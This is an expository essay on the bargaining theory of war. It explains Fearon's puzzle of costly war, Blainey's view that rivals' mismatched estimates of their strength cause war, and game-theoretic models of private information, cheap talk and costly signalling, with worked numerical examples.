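# Mismatched estimates of relative strength as a cause of war

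## Why costly wars need an explanation

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a breakdown in negotiation. Fighting destroys lives, money and often part of what is in dispute, so it leaves the two rivals with less to divide. Some settlement should have left both better off, and theorists have to explain why the rivals didn't reach it. One well-known explanation is that they had mismatched estimates of their relative strength, meaning each side's chance of winning a war between them.

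In *Paradigm Shift*, a short history of the field, Lake and Wan (2025) describe an older approach, which held that a state went to war because it wanted something, such as territory or status, and valued it more than what it would lose in winning it. Finding the motive was therefore enough to explain the war. But states often have such motives without fighting. When researchers counted all the pairs of states that could have fought, and not only those that did, they found that most stayed at peace, including some with real conflicts of interest. Lake and Wan report that the widely used textbooks now mostly take a newer view, in which a conflict of interest is necessary but not sufficient for war. The likely winner of a war can expect a better deal than the likely loser, but the loser can grant that deal without a battle. On this view, power therefore affects who gets more but does not by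 itself make war more or less likely.

### The puzzle of cost

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) gave the puzzle its standard form. War can look like a reasonable gamble to both governments beforehand, but in hindsight both would have done better to reach the same outcome without fighting. This is true even if the losses were small or the victor gained more than it lost, because the victor still lost something. The only exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. Since both governments know in advance that war will bring losses, Fearon asks what prevents them from agreeing to a settlement that avoids those losses.

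Similar puzzles turn up outside international politics. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares war to a strike, which costs both the workers and the employer and often ends in a contract they could have signed on the first day. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, imagines a poker game in which an official burns part of every player's holdings after each round. Players in such a game would want to settle their accounts quickly, so it would be odd if they kept playing.

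A familiar answer is anarchy, the absence of a government above states. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of this view, wrote that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. Fearon accepts that anarchy leaves states free to use force. But that freedom doesn't explain why they would choose such a costly method, and Waltz's version of the argument doesn't show why the lack of a world government should stop two states from striking a deal.

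Fearon also sets aside two explanations that he thinks important: leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He asks whether war can happen without either, between two states that each act as a single, rational decision-maker. Real governments often don't act this way, and Lake and Wan call doubts about leaders' rationality the theory's major challenge. The rational case is still a useful benchmark because it shows which wars can be explained without appealing to error or selfish leaders.

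### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A settlement gives A a share x, between 0 and 1, and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. Both costs are positive and in the same units as the prize.

What a side expects to get from fighting, after its costs, is its war value. For A this is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or simply p − cA. For B it is 1 − p − cB. A war value is also the least that a side will accept in a settlement, since it can always fight instead. A therefore prefers a share x to war when

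x > p − cA,

and B prefers the same settlement when 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to

x < p + cB.

Every share between p − cA and p + cB satisfies both conditions, and these shares form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever fighting is costly.

The chance of victory p moves the range without changing its width. If each side's cost is 0.1 and A has a 70% chance of winning, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If A's chance is 30%, it runs from 0.2 to 0.4. A weak state should expect a poor settlement, but that is still better for it than a war it would probably lose. When p is close to 0 or 1, the range can reach the limits of the prize. With a 10% chance of winning and a cost of 0.2, A's war value is below zero, so A would rather give up everything than fight.

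Fearon illustrates the result with two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each player. Neither should accept less than that, and both gain from any split that gives each of them more, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 in whole dollars. The $40 gap between $30 and $70 equals the two players' combined cost of war.

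The example also shows that both sides can expect to gain from a war that is worse for each of them than an available agreement. Suppose that without a war or a deal neither player gets any of the $100. Each then expects $30 from war and nothing from peace, so both have a reason to fight, but an even split pays each $50. This is the problem with another common explanation, that war is rational when both sides expect more from fighting than from staying at peace. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave that explanation an influential mathematical form.

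### What the result assumes

Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that a bargaining range exists.

The argument assumes only that there is some true probability that A would win, and that both sides know there is one, whatever their own estimates of it. The $100 example assumes more, since both players know that the odds are even. Under the weaker assumption, rational states would still know that there is a range of settlements both should prefer to war, even if they didn't know where it lay. But if their estimates are too optimistic when taken together, they can fail to find it, because each side insists on a share in line with its own estimate and the two shares may add up to more than the prize.

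**No love of risk.** A risk-neutral side values a sure half of the prize as much as an even chance at all of it, and a cautious side values the sure half more. Either would rather divide the prize in proportion to the odds, with x equal to p, than fight, because the settlement is worth at least as much as the gamble and avoids the cost of war. Caution also widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If each player in the $100 example valued a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the money was worth half as much as all of it, the range would run from $9 to $91.

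If the players love risk, by contrast, there may be no split that both prefer to war. Suppose each player values a share of the $100 at the square of that share, so that half the money is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. War is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each player, but each now needs about $55 for certain to match it, and $100 is not enough to give both that much. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have held power, with Hitler as a possible exception.

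**The argument assumes a divisible prize.** If the $100 were a single object that only one player could own, the other would get $0, which is less than its war value of $30, so it would rather fight. (Had war cost each player $60, the war value would be −$10, and the player left out would let the object go.) The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and alternating between two kings would hardly have been practical. But Fearon thinks that truly indivisible issues are rare. Most disputes have several parts, and states can pay each other or bring in other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

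Powell (2006) corrects this part of the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. War over an indivisible object is in effect a costly lottery, and the two sides could hold the same lottery without fighting. A coin toss for the $100 object is worth $50 to each player, against $30 for war. Risk-lovers would also prefer the toss, since it offers them the same gamble without the cost of war. So even when the second or third assumption fails, both sides prefer some agreement to fighting. But once the coin lands, the loser holds nothing and can still expect $30 from a war, which gives them a reason to start one. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties would prefer arbitration to an expensive trial, but only if the ruling binds the loser.

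This seems right, and it makes indivisible prizes a case of promises that a side cannot be trusted to keep, rather than a separate category. Lake and Wan still list indivisible issues separately, and point to territory with religious or national meaning. But the correction does not remove the problem with the first assumption, because Powell makes his argument for cases in which both sides have the same information and agree on the odds of winning the war. Two sides that disagreed about the odds would also disagree about how to weight the coin.

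### Strength and resolve

Strength and resolve both make a state bargain harder. Resolve is a state's willingness to bear the costs of fighting for what is at stake. The model represents strength by p and resolve through the costs cA and cB. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs even if neither expects much damage.

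In the $100 example, suppose that A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. A's war value rises to $40 and B's falls to $20, so the range for A's share shifts from $30–$70 to $40–$80. Now suppose the odds stay even, but A comes to care so much about the money that the war costs it the equivalent of $5 instead of $20. A's war value rises to $45, B's stays at $30, and the range narrows to $45–$70. A can hold out for more in both cases, but B's own prospects in the war worsen only when A is stronger. B therefore learns about its own chances when it learns about A's strength, but not when it learns about A's resolve.

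Many accounts of particular wars focus on resolve. Fearon cites the view that North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend South Korea in 1950, and that the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend the North. In practice, resolve and strength can be hard to separate. A population's readiness to endure a long war looks like resolve, but Fearon also counts it among the factors that affect who would win.

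### Who knows what

The rest of the theory depends on what each side knows, and it uses four terms from game theory.

Private information is something relevant to the outcome that one side knows and the other does not, such as a player's hand in poker. Gartzke points out that if each player held the same cards in every round, the others would soon learn them and betting would become pointless.

A type is one of the possible versions of a side that its rival cannot tell apart. For example, a government may not know whether its rival is strong or weak, so it has to act on its estimate of how likely each is.

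Two sides have a common prior if they would hold the same beliefs given the same information. Two friends who haven't looked at a shuffled deck agree that the top card has a one-in-four chance of being a heart. If one of them peeks, their beliefs differ, but only because of the peek. Fearon takes this standard from the game theorist John Harsanyi. It is demanding because it rules out two equally informed general staffs honestly reaching different forecasts.

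A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A teacher creates common knowledge by announcing a test in front of the class, but not by telling each pupil separately, because then no pupil can be sure that the others have heard. Fey and Ramsay give a military example in *Mutual Optimism and War*. Britain had the advantage of being an island in the Second World War, and this was clearly not private information.

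If the odds and both sides' costs are common knowledge, the two sides in the model do not fight. Fearon shows this for the case in which A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight. A asks for p + cB, which is $70 in the example, and B accepts the remaining $30 because it would get no more by fighting. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires identifying what this model leaves out.

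The two main kinds of explanation are private information and commitment problems, although Powell mentions others that have had some attention, such as conflicts of interest between leaders and their countries. In the first kind, at least one side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength belongs here if the disagreement comes from private information. In the second kind, both sides may know everything that matters, but a deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot commit to keeping it.

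## The view that wars begin when rivals disagree about their strength

The best-known statement of this view is Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973). Blainey, an Australian historian, studied every international war since 1700, as Kirkus Reviews noted. He noticed that leaders tended to be optimistic when they went to war, and that both sides often expected to win. He concluded that when a diplomatic crisis ends in war, it is usually because the two sides "have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". If they agreed about who was stronger, the weaker side would give way and neither would need to fight.

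### Blainey's argument

Blainey compares diplomats to merchants, because what a government demands for a concession, and what it offers for one, depend on how strong it thinks it is. But strength is much harder to measure in peacetime than the value of copper or a currency, so a government can overrate its own strength for years, as long as no rival is ready to fight over the error. Blainey objects to saying that a breakdown in diplomacy "led to" a war, because he thinks disagreement about the two sides' relative strength causes both the breakdown and the war.

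The disagreement matters only if the two countries have something to settle. Prussia and Afghanistan probably had contradictory ideas of their relative strength in the nineteenth century, but they did not go to war. Prussia and France did too, and they went to war in 1870, each fairly confident of winning. Blainey interprets the 1930s the same way. Germany was weak through the 1920s, after its defeat in 1918, and France had the advantage in their disputes. Once Germany rearmed, its leaders' estimate of German strength no longer matched those in Paris and London.

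Blainey disagreed with the many theorists who believed that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Power is most uneven just after a decisive war, and he says that some of Europe's most pronounced periods of peace followed the wars he lists as its most decisive, which ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945. The eighteenth century, by contrast, had long, inconclusive wars and short periods of peace. The War of the Austrian Succession lasted eight years and ended in 1748 with a treaty that changed little, and the Seven Years War began eight years later. When Britain and France made peace in 1802, France was dominant on land and Britain at sea. Neither had shown that it was stronger, and the peace lasted little more than a year.

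On this account, a decisive war brings peace because it leaves both sides agreeing on who is stronger. Blainey adds that such agreement rarely lasts a generation, because memories of the war fade, new leaders blame the old ones for the defeat, and armies, economies and alliances change.

This evidence is suggestive, but Blainey's evidence of optimism comes from wars that happened. Leaders may have been just as optimistic in crises that ended peacefully, in which case optimism would not explain why other crises led to war. The evidence from periods of peace partly makes up for this, but it depends on which wars count as decisive. Blainey counts the First World War, although the next general war followed about twenty years later, and he accepts that decisive wars did not always lead to a long peace. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, Lehmann calls Germany's defeat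 in 1918 indecisive and treats the short peace as support for Blainey. If a critic can classify a war after seeing how long the peace lasted, the pattern is hard to disprove. The victors in decisive wars also often disarm the loser or remove its rulers, which could keep the peace whatever each side believed about its relative strength.

### Where the optimism comes from

Blainey thought that leaders considered many things when they judged their chances. The Hoover Institution's review of the book lists seven:

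- military strength, and the ability to use it where the war would take place
- how other countries would behave
- unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country
- memories of what earlier wars were like
- prosperity, and whether the economy could support the war
- nationalism and ideology
- the personality and abilities of the leaders on both sides

Leaders' estimates of their strength depend partly on calculation, but Blainey did not think that calculation explained their optimism. Fearon quotes him as blaming "moods which cannot be grounded in fact" that influence seemingly rational assessments. Blainey also blamed patriotic feeling, crowd psychology and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with people who agree with them. Wars were more common when confidence in an economic recovery was growing. In the eighteenth century, a new monarch or a revolt often temporarily weakened a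 kingdom, but its rulers usually bargained as if nothing had changed. Their rivals saw a much weaker kingdom, and each side then asked for far more than the other would give.

Later writers still treat optimism as a major cause of war. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera lists five conditions that make war more likely, including false optimism, a first-strike advantage and fluctuations in power, and argues that only false optimism is still common today. Psychologists add that a more general source of optimism is overconfidence, people's tendency to overrate their own abilities and prospects.

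The First World War is Blainey's favourite example. After it began, the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany's rapid development had tempted many people to overestimate its strength. Blainey also points out that policymakers ignored Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who predicted in the 1890s that a modern war would be long, murderous and fought from trenches. But according to 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War*, an encyclopedia article updated in 2025, recent research has overturned the belief that military and political elites in 1914 expected a short war. Leaders who expected a long war could still have expected to win it, but they would have had less reason to think that winning would take little sacrifice.

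### When no settlement is left

The bargaining model shows how large a disagreement has to be before it rules out a settlement. Suppose that A thinks it would win with probability pA, and B thinks that it, B, would win with probability pB. If they agreed about the odds, these two numbers would add up to 1. A will accept a share x of the prize only if

x > pA − cA.

B will accept the remainder only if 1 − x > pB − cB, or

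x < 1 − pB + cB.

A share can meet both conditions only if pA − cA is less than 1 − pB + cB. Rearranging this, some settlement is acceptable to both sides when

pA + pB < 1 + cA + cB,

and the bargaining range disappears when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + cA + cB. In the $100 example from the previous section, war costs each player $20, or 0.2 of the prize, so the estimates must add up to more than 1.4. Two players who are both certain of victory each expect $100 − $20 = $80 from war. Together they demand $160, and there is only $100 to divide.

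| A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that B wins | Sum | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Acceptable shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | $30 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 65% | 65% | 1.3 | $45 | $45 | $45 to $55 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.6 | $60 | $60 | none |
| 100% | 30% | 1.3 | $80 | $10 | $80 to $90 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.5 | $80 | $30 | none |
| 100% | 100% | 2.0 | $80 | $80 | none |

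The table shows that both sides can expect to win and still have room for a deal, as when each puts its chance at 65%. Evidence that both governments expected victory, which is most of what Blainey offers, therefore doesn't show that no settlement was acceptable to both. The table also shows that an error by one side can rule out a deal. If the true odds are even and B knows this, but A is certain of winning, no settlement is acceptable to both. The argument therefore doesn't require both sides to expect victory. Simon & Schuster, the publisher of Blainey's 2025 edition, says that in some of the wars he studied one side expected to win and the other expected only to avoid defeat.

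Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan gives rough figures for such a case. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. These probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so both sides would have accepted a settlement only if the combined costs of war were worth at least about half of what was in dispute.

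Expected costs matter as much as expected victory. If each player in the $100 example expects to lose only $5 in a war, the limit falls from 1.4 to 1.1. Two players who each put their chance of winning at 60% would then demand $55 each, more than the $100 available, so they could not reach a deal. If they expected to lose $20 each, they could settle easily. This fits Blainey's observation that war is unlikely when both sides expect to win but think victory will take a long time. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar include the length of the war, its costs and the behaviour of allies among the things a government must estimate before it knows what fighting is worth.

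Blainey suggested that states which agree about their relative power are very unlikely to fight. Fearon shows that they still might, because A can know the odds of victory exactly but misjudge how much B minds the costs of war. A may then take more than B will tolerate. This limits Blainey's claim to some wars, but the condition above still holds.

Slantchev and Tarar raise a different problem, that optimism explains why two sides refuse each other's terms but not how the refusal leads to war. If leaders are irrational, the answer may be that each is convinced of their side's superiority, thinks the other cannot see the truth, and is willing to fight to teach the other a lesson. If both leaders are rational, each should wonder why the other is so confident. A later section discusses the argument that this would prevent the war.

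### How fighting brings estimates together

If a war begins because rivals disagree about their strength, it should end when they agree. Blainey credits part of this idea to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in 1904 that the best way to prevent a war would be to know exactly how strong the two sides were, but that they could often learn this only by fighting. Blainey compares the end of a war to an audited set of accounts. After a decisive war, the two sides may still disagree about the margin, but not about who is stronger.

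Donald Wittman formalized the argument in 1979. In his model, a war ends when both sides expect more from a settlement than from fighting on. A victory in battle does not necessarily bring a settlement closer, because the winner asks for more while the loser accepts less. Suppose both players in the $100 example put their chance of winning at 80%, so each demands $60. A then wins a battle. If A's estimate rises to 90% and B's falls to 70%, A demands $70 and B demands $50, and the total is still $120. They can settle only if B's estimate falls by considerably more than A's rises. If B's estimate falls to 45%, B demands $25, and they can agree to give A between $70 and $75.

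In 2003 Slantchev developed this idea into the "principle of convergence", which holds that fighting stops being useful once it no longer gives the two sides new information. In his model, they learn from the results of battles and from each other's offers. A side can make a tough offer to look stronger than it is, but it can't fake the result of a battle as easily. States that care enough about the future put off an agreement and accept the losses of war until they have learned more about their prospects, because a deal made too early might lock them into poor terms.

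Testing this requires information about what happened during wars, and for a long time researchers mostly had data on wars as a whole. Ramsay's *Settling It on the Field* was among the first studies to use data on individual battles. He used a sample from twentieth-century wars to test how casualties, the distribution of power and information from the battlefield affected the decision to stop fighting. Min (2021) later assembled a much larger dataset, with the dates and outcomes of 1,708 battles in 97 wars between states since 1823.

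Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, tested the argument directly. Scholars agreed that leaders might settle when new information made them less optimistic, but disagreed about how much this mattered and what kind of information had this effect. Weisiger collected data on when each country's battle deaths occurred in wars of the past two centuries, and used it to track the amount of fighting and each side's fortunes over time. Wars were more likely to end in a settlement after more fighting, and countries were more willing to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened.

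The theory predicts both findings, but other theories could too. Longer fighting also makes countries poorer and more tired, and a country that has just lost part of its army may concede because its chances have fallen, even if it never misjudged them. Separating these explanations would require evidence of what leaders believed before and after the battles.

The theory also seems to fit short wars better than long ones. In *Logics of War*, which combines statistics with nine case studies, Weisiger finds that leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. If so, mistaken optimism can start a war but doesn't easily explain why a few wars last for years and kill a large part of the population.

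### Disagreement without secrets

The theory so far does not explain why two governments would disagree about their relative strength. One possible explanation is that each has secrets. Another, from Smith and Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), is that two rivals can know the same things and still begin with different beliefs about who would win.

In their model, a war is a series of battles, each moving one side a step closer to complete victory and the other a step closer to collapse. The two sides can bargain between battles. Each starts with its own belief about how likely it is to win a battle, and revises this belief as the results come in. Neither side has to be hiding anything, and each may know what the other believes but think it is wrong.

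As a simplified example, suppose that A starts out as confident as if it had already won eight of ten battles, and that B is equally confident in itself. Each side adds the results of real battles to its imaginary ten and treats its share of wins as its chance of winning the war. Before the first battle, the two estimates are 80% each and add up to 160%, which is too high for a settlement in the $100 example. The two sides then win five battles each. Each side's record is now 13 wins out of 20, so each estimate falls to 65%, the sum falls to 130%, and they can agree on a share for A between $45 and $55.

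If A wins nine of the ten battles instead, its record is 17 out of 20 and B's is 9 out of 20. The estimates are 85% and 45%, which again add up to 1.3, and the acceptable shares for A are now between $65 and $75. In this example, whether a deal is possible depends on the number of battles, and its terms depend on the results. This is close to the pattern Weisiger found.

Smith and Stam's model also predicts that a new dispute between the same rivals is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, because they learn more from a long war. If they do fight again, the second war is likely to be shorter if the first was long and costly. The first prediction is hard to reconcile with Blainey's history, in which the long wars of the eighteenth century led to short periods of peace and the shorter wars of the nineteenth century to longer ones. Blainey argues that this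 happened because the earlier wars were indecisive and left the question of strength open. But in the example above, rivals learn as much from a drawn war as from a one-sided war. They learn that they are evenly matched, and two sides that agree on even odds have as much room for a settlement as two sides that agree on 90 to 10.

The main objection to different starting beliefs is the Harsanyi doctrine, which Fearon adopts. Under this doctrine, rational people can hold different beliefs only if they have different information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a related result, the agreement theorem. If two people have a common prior, and their estimates of how likely something is are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

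The proof is by contradiction. If it is common knowledge that A puts its chance of winning at 60%, then A would give that estimate in every situation consistent with the two sides' common knowledge, whatever it had privately learned. A's average chance of winning across those situations, according to the common prior, is therefore 60%. If it is also common knowledge that B puts A's chance at 40%, the same reasoning gives an average of 40%. Both averages are taken over the same situations with the same prior, so they can't differ.

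The theorem applies only if the estimates are common knowledge. *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay, 2005) uses this to argue that Smith and Stam do not need different starting beliefs. In its example, two countries, A and B, watch other countries use a new weapon in a war. There are six equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 6, and A would beat B only in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. A knows only that the situation is 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of winning at one half. B knows only that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts A's chance at one third and its own at two thirds.

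Both countries then learn from the war that they can rule out situation 6. A now knows that the situation is 2 and is certain that it would win. B still can't tell whether the situation is 2 or 5, so it thinks the odds are even. The same news has pushed their estimates further apart. In the $100 example, it would also have removed the bargaining range, since the sum of their estimated chances of winning rises from about 1.17 to 1.5.

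An honest conversation would end this disagreement. A would be certain of victory only in situation 1 or 2, so if B learned that A was certain, it could rule out situation 5 and conclude that A would win. B would have to believe A, though, and A may have reasons to bluff. In Smith and Stam's model, the same conversation might not settle the disagreement, because B could accept that A was sincere and still think A was wrong.

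Fey and Ramsay also think that different starting beliefs explain too little. They say that blaming war on such beliefs is like saying that nations fight because they like to. Fey and Ramsay treat differences in outlook that come from governments' education, culture or experience as differences in information, and they think a theory should explain how these arose and why they lasted. In support, they cite a later argument by Aumann that rational people whose views differ because of their experience must still have a common prior.

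The best reply is that the evidence cannot produce the agreement that the doctrine requires. Two people who have watched the same coin land a thousand times should agree about the next toss, but nobody has such a record for an untried weapon or a new plan for how an army should fight. The rules of probability determine how to change an estimate when evidence arrives, but not which estimate to start from. Two general staffs could therefore watch the same trials of a new tank, have all the same information, and still disagree about how much the trials showed about a real battle. Each could also know that the other disagreed without seeing this as a reason to change its mind.

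Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors who disagree might settle their disagreement by fighting. Fearon would not call such actors fully rational. He accepts that analysts may reach different conclusions because war is so complicated, but treats this as bounded rationality, a limited ability to work through a hard problem.

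Some of this is a dispute about the word "rational". Whether or not the word applies, the two general staffs would still disagree after showing each other all their files. Fey and Ramsay's complaint that different starting beliefs explain too little seems too strong, because Smith and Stam's model makes predictions about later disputes that could prove false. But the complaint does apply to anyone who infers different starting beliefs just because a war took place. To avoid this, a historian would need prewar records showing that the two governments had much the same information and drew different conclusions from it. If the records show instead that each government lacked something the other knew, the disagreement came from secrets, and the historian must explain why the two didn't share them.

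## The view that secrets and bluffing keep the disagreement alive

Governments know more than their rivals about the quality of their own forces, their plans, how long their population would tolerate the fighting, and sometimes which allies would join in. Many accounts of war relied on these differences alone, but Fearon thought they were only a first step. A rational government knows that its rival has secrets too, so it knows its own estimate is incomplete. Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, so an explanation of war has to include what stops them.

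Researchers in law and economics had encountered the same problem in lawsuits. They first attributed expensive trials to the litigants' different expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to what each litigant privately knew about its own case.

Fearon argues that each government wants to avoid the losses of war but also wants a good deal, and the second aim gives it an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. Exaggerating its strength or resolve may win it concessions now and deter challenges later. It can also have reasons to conceal its war plans, since a rival that learns them can prepare, and a first strike works better against an enemy that does not expect it. Some governments also hide their willingness to fight because they don't want to look like the aggressor.

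### A gamble on the other side's strength

Slantchev and Tarar use a general form of the following model, which shows how a secret can lead to war. A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B is either strong, with a 0.7 probability of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 probability. B knows which, but A knows only the probability q that B is strong. A offers B a share of the prize, and B either accepts or fights.

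B's war value is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it is strong and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it is weak. A's two sensible offers are therefore 0.6, which both types accept, and 0.3, which only weak B accepts. An offer between the two is worse for A than 0.3, because strong B would still reject it and weak B would have taken less.

| A's offer to B | Result if B is weak | Result if B is strong | What A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
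| 0.6 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | B accepts, A keeps 0.7 | War, worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A | 0.7 − 0.5q |

A does better with the low offer when 0.7 − 0.5q is more than 0.4, or equivalently when q is below 0.6. A then makes the low offer, and war follows if B turns out to be strong. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off, because A accepts a higher chance of war in return for better terms if there is peace.

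The general threshold follows from what A stands to gain and lose. Let pS be strong B's chance of winning and pW weak B's. If B is weak, the low offer saves A the difference between the two war values, pS − pW. If B is strong, A fights when it could have settled. It then pays its own cost of war, cA, and also loses the amount cB, which it could have kept for itself in a settlement because B wanted to avoid that cost. A gambles when

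(1 − q)(pS − pW) > q(cA + cB),

which rearranges to

q < (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If war cost each side only 0.01, it would rise to about 0.94, and A would gamble unless it was almost sure that B was strong. If war cost each side 0.3, it would fall to one third. A is more willing to take the risk when war costs less and when the hidden difference in B's strength is larger.

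The gamble can be very bad for the two sides together. If q is 0.59, A expects 0.405 from the low offer and 0.4 from the safe one, so to gain 0.005 on average it accepts a 59% chance of a war that would destroy 0.2.

A can also gamble when a settlement is available that both sides prefer to war. If q is 0.5, A puts its own chance of winning at 45%, and strong B puts its chance at 70%. These add up to 1.15, which is less than the 1.2 needed to empty the bargaining range. A could offer 0.6 and have peace, but it prefers to try for more. (Political scientists disagree about whether to call this war through optimism, a dispute that the next section takes up.)

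The same trade-off arises when B's secret is its resolve. In the $100 example, suppose both players know the odds are even and that war would cost A $20, but B's cost could be anything from $0 to $40, all equally likely. A could safely ask for $50. If it asks for $60 instead, B gets $40 by accepting and $50 minus its cost by fighting, so there is a 25% chance that B's cost is below $10 and it fights. A then expects 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $30 = $52.50, which is the best it can do. Fearon proves that some risk of war remains under broad conditions, as long as A's own costs are not too large.

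### Why announcements convey nothing

B could try to prevent the war by telling A which type it is. Suppose q is 0.5, and A offers 0.6 to a B that claims to be strong and 0.3 to one that does not. Weak B then gains 0.3 by claiming to be strong, so both types make the claim. A learns nothing from it and goes back to offering 0.3, so strong B has to fight even though it told the truth.

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. Fearon adds cheap talk to his model by letting B say anything it likes about its interests before A makes a demand. If some statement led A to demand less, B would make that statement however willing it really was to fight. A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. Fearon's proof covers secrets about the costs of war and assumes that A does not choose at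 random between demands. He suspected that the result held without this assumption but could not prove it.

Talk can be useful in some negotiations. Fearon notes that the result can change if the two sides expect to face each other in similar disputes often enough for reputation to matter. In other models, parties can use cheap talk to show that they are serious about negotiating. But in a single dispute over who gets more, every type of B would like A to believe that B is strong.

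### Signals that cost something

A costly signal can work where a statement fails, if a weaker or less resolved side would not find it worth the price. Fearon lists five common ways for a government to signal:

- building weapons
- mobilising troops
- signing alliance treaties
- supporting troops in a foreign country
- making a public commitment that would hurt the leaders at home if they broke it

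Making a signal expensive may not be enough, however. Suppose that once A knows B's type, it gives B a share equal to B's chance of winning, which is 0.7 if B is strong and 0.4 if B is weak. Weak B would gain 0.3 by passing for strong, so a signal with a fixed cost must cost at least 0.3 to deter it from bluffing. Strong B would then keep at most 0.4 after sending the signal, but it could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would fight instead.

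A signal that creates a risk of war works better, because strong B has less to fear from a war. Suppose that B mobilises its army, which starts a war with probability r and otherwise convinces A that B is strong. Weak B expects 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r from mobilising. It gains nothing by doing so if this is no more than the 0.4 it can get by admitting its weakness, which requires r to be at least 0.75. At r = 0.75, strong B expects 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.625 from mobilising, slightly more than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so it mobilises. The signal therefore separates the two types only if it carries at least a 75% chance of war.

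The numbers in this example are extreme, but Fearon also concludes that costly signals don't usually remove the danger of miscalculation and may increase it, because the actions that best prove a government's resolve are often those that could start a war. Slantchev and Tarar count costly signalling and the risk-return trade-off as the two ways rational but optimistic governments end up fighting.

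War can also be a signal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may look for a fight to show that it is stronger than others think, and a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is not as weak as it looks. A small nation may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer, as Finland and the Chechens did against Moscow. Some people similarly explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam by saying the United States feared that backing down in one place would invite challenges elsewhere.

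### Why a strong side may pretend to be weak

So far, strong B has wanted A to know it is strong. Fearon thought governments' reasons to conceal their strength could also help explain disagreement about it, but said nobody had worked out the theory. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) took up the problem and showed why a strong government may pretend to be weak during a crisis. During bargaining, it wants its rival to think it is strong, because it then gets better terms. But if the two sides fight, it would rather the enemy had underestimated it.

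Now suppose that strong B's 70% chance of winning in the two-type example depends on catching A unprepared. If A learned that B was strong, it would prepare, and B's chance would fall to 55%. That would lower the value of war to B from 0.6 to 0.45, so A would need to offer only 0.45. Strong B does better to say nothing, reject the low offer and fight with a 70% chance of winning, which is worth 0.6 to it.

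This makes bargaining harder for A, because it can no longer assume that B is weak when B sends no signal. Even a signal that was easy to send and perfectly convincing would not always solve the problem, since a strong B might choose not to send it.

### Secrets about strength and secrets about costs

In these examples A makes a single offer, so a better procedure might avoid the war. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked which secrets would create a risk of war under any procedure, including long negotiations, mediation and arbitration.

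The revelation principle, a result from economics, makes it possible to determine whether any procedure can guarantee peace without examining every one. An equilibrium of a procedure is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by acting differently on its own. For any such equilibrium, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcome, in which each side reports its type to a neutral party and does best by telling the truth. If no truthful procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

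Fey and Ramsay assume that the two sides have a common prior and that neither side's type provides any information about the other's. They also assume that agreements are voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement and fight, even after seeing the terms and drawing conclusions from them.

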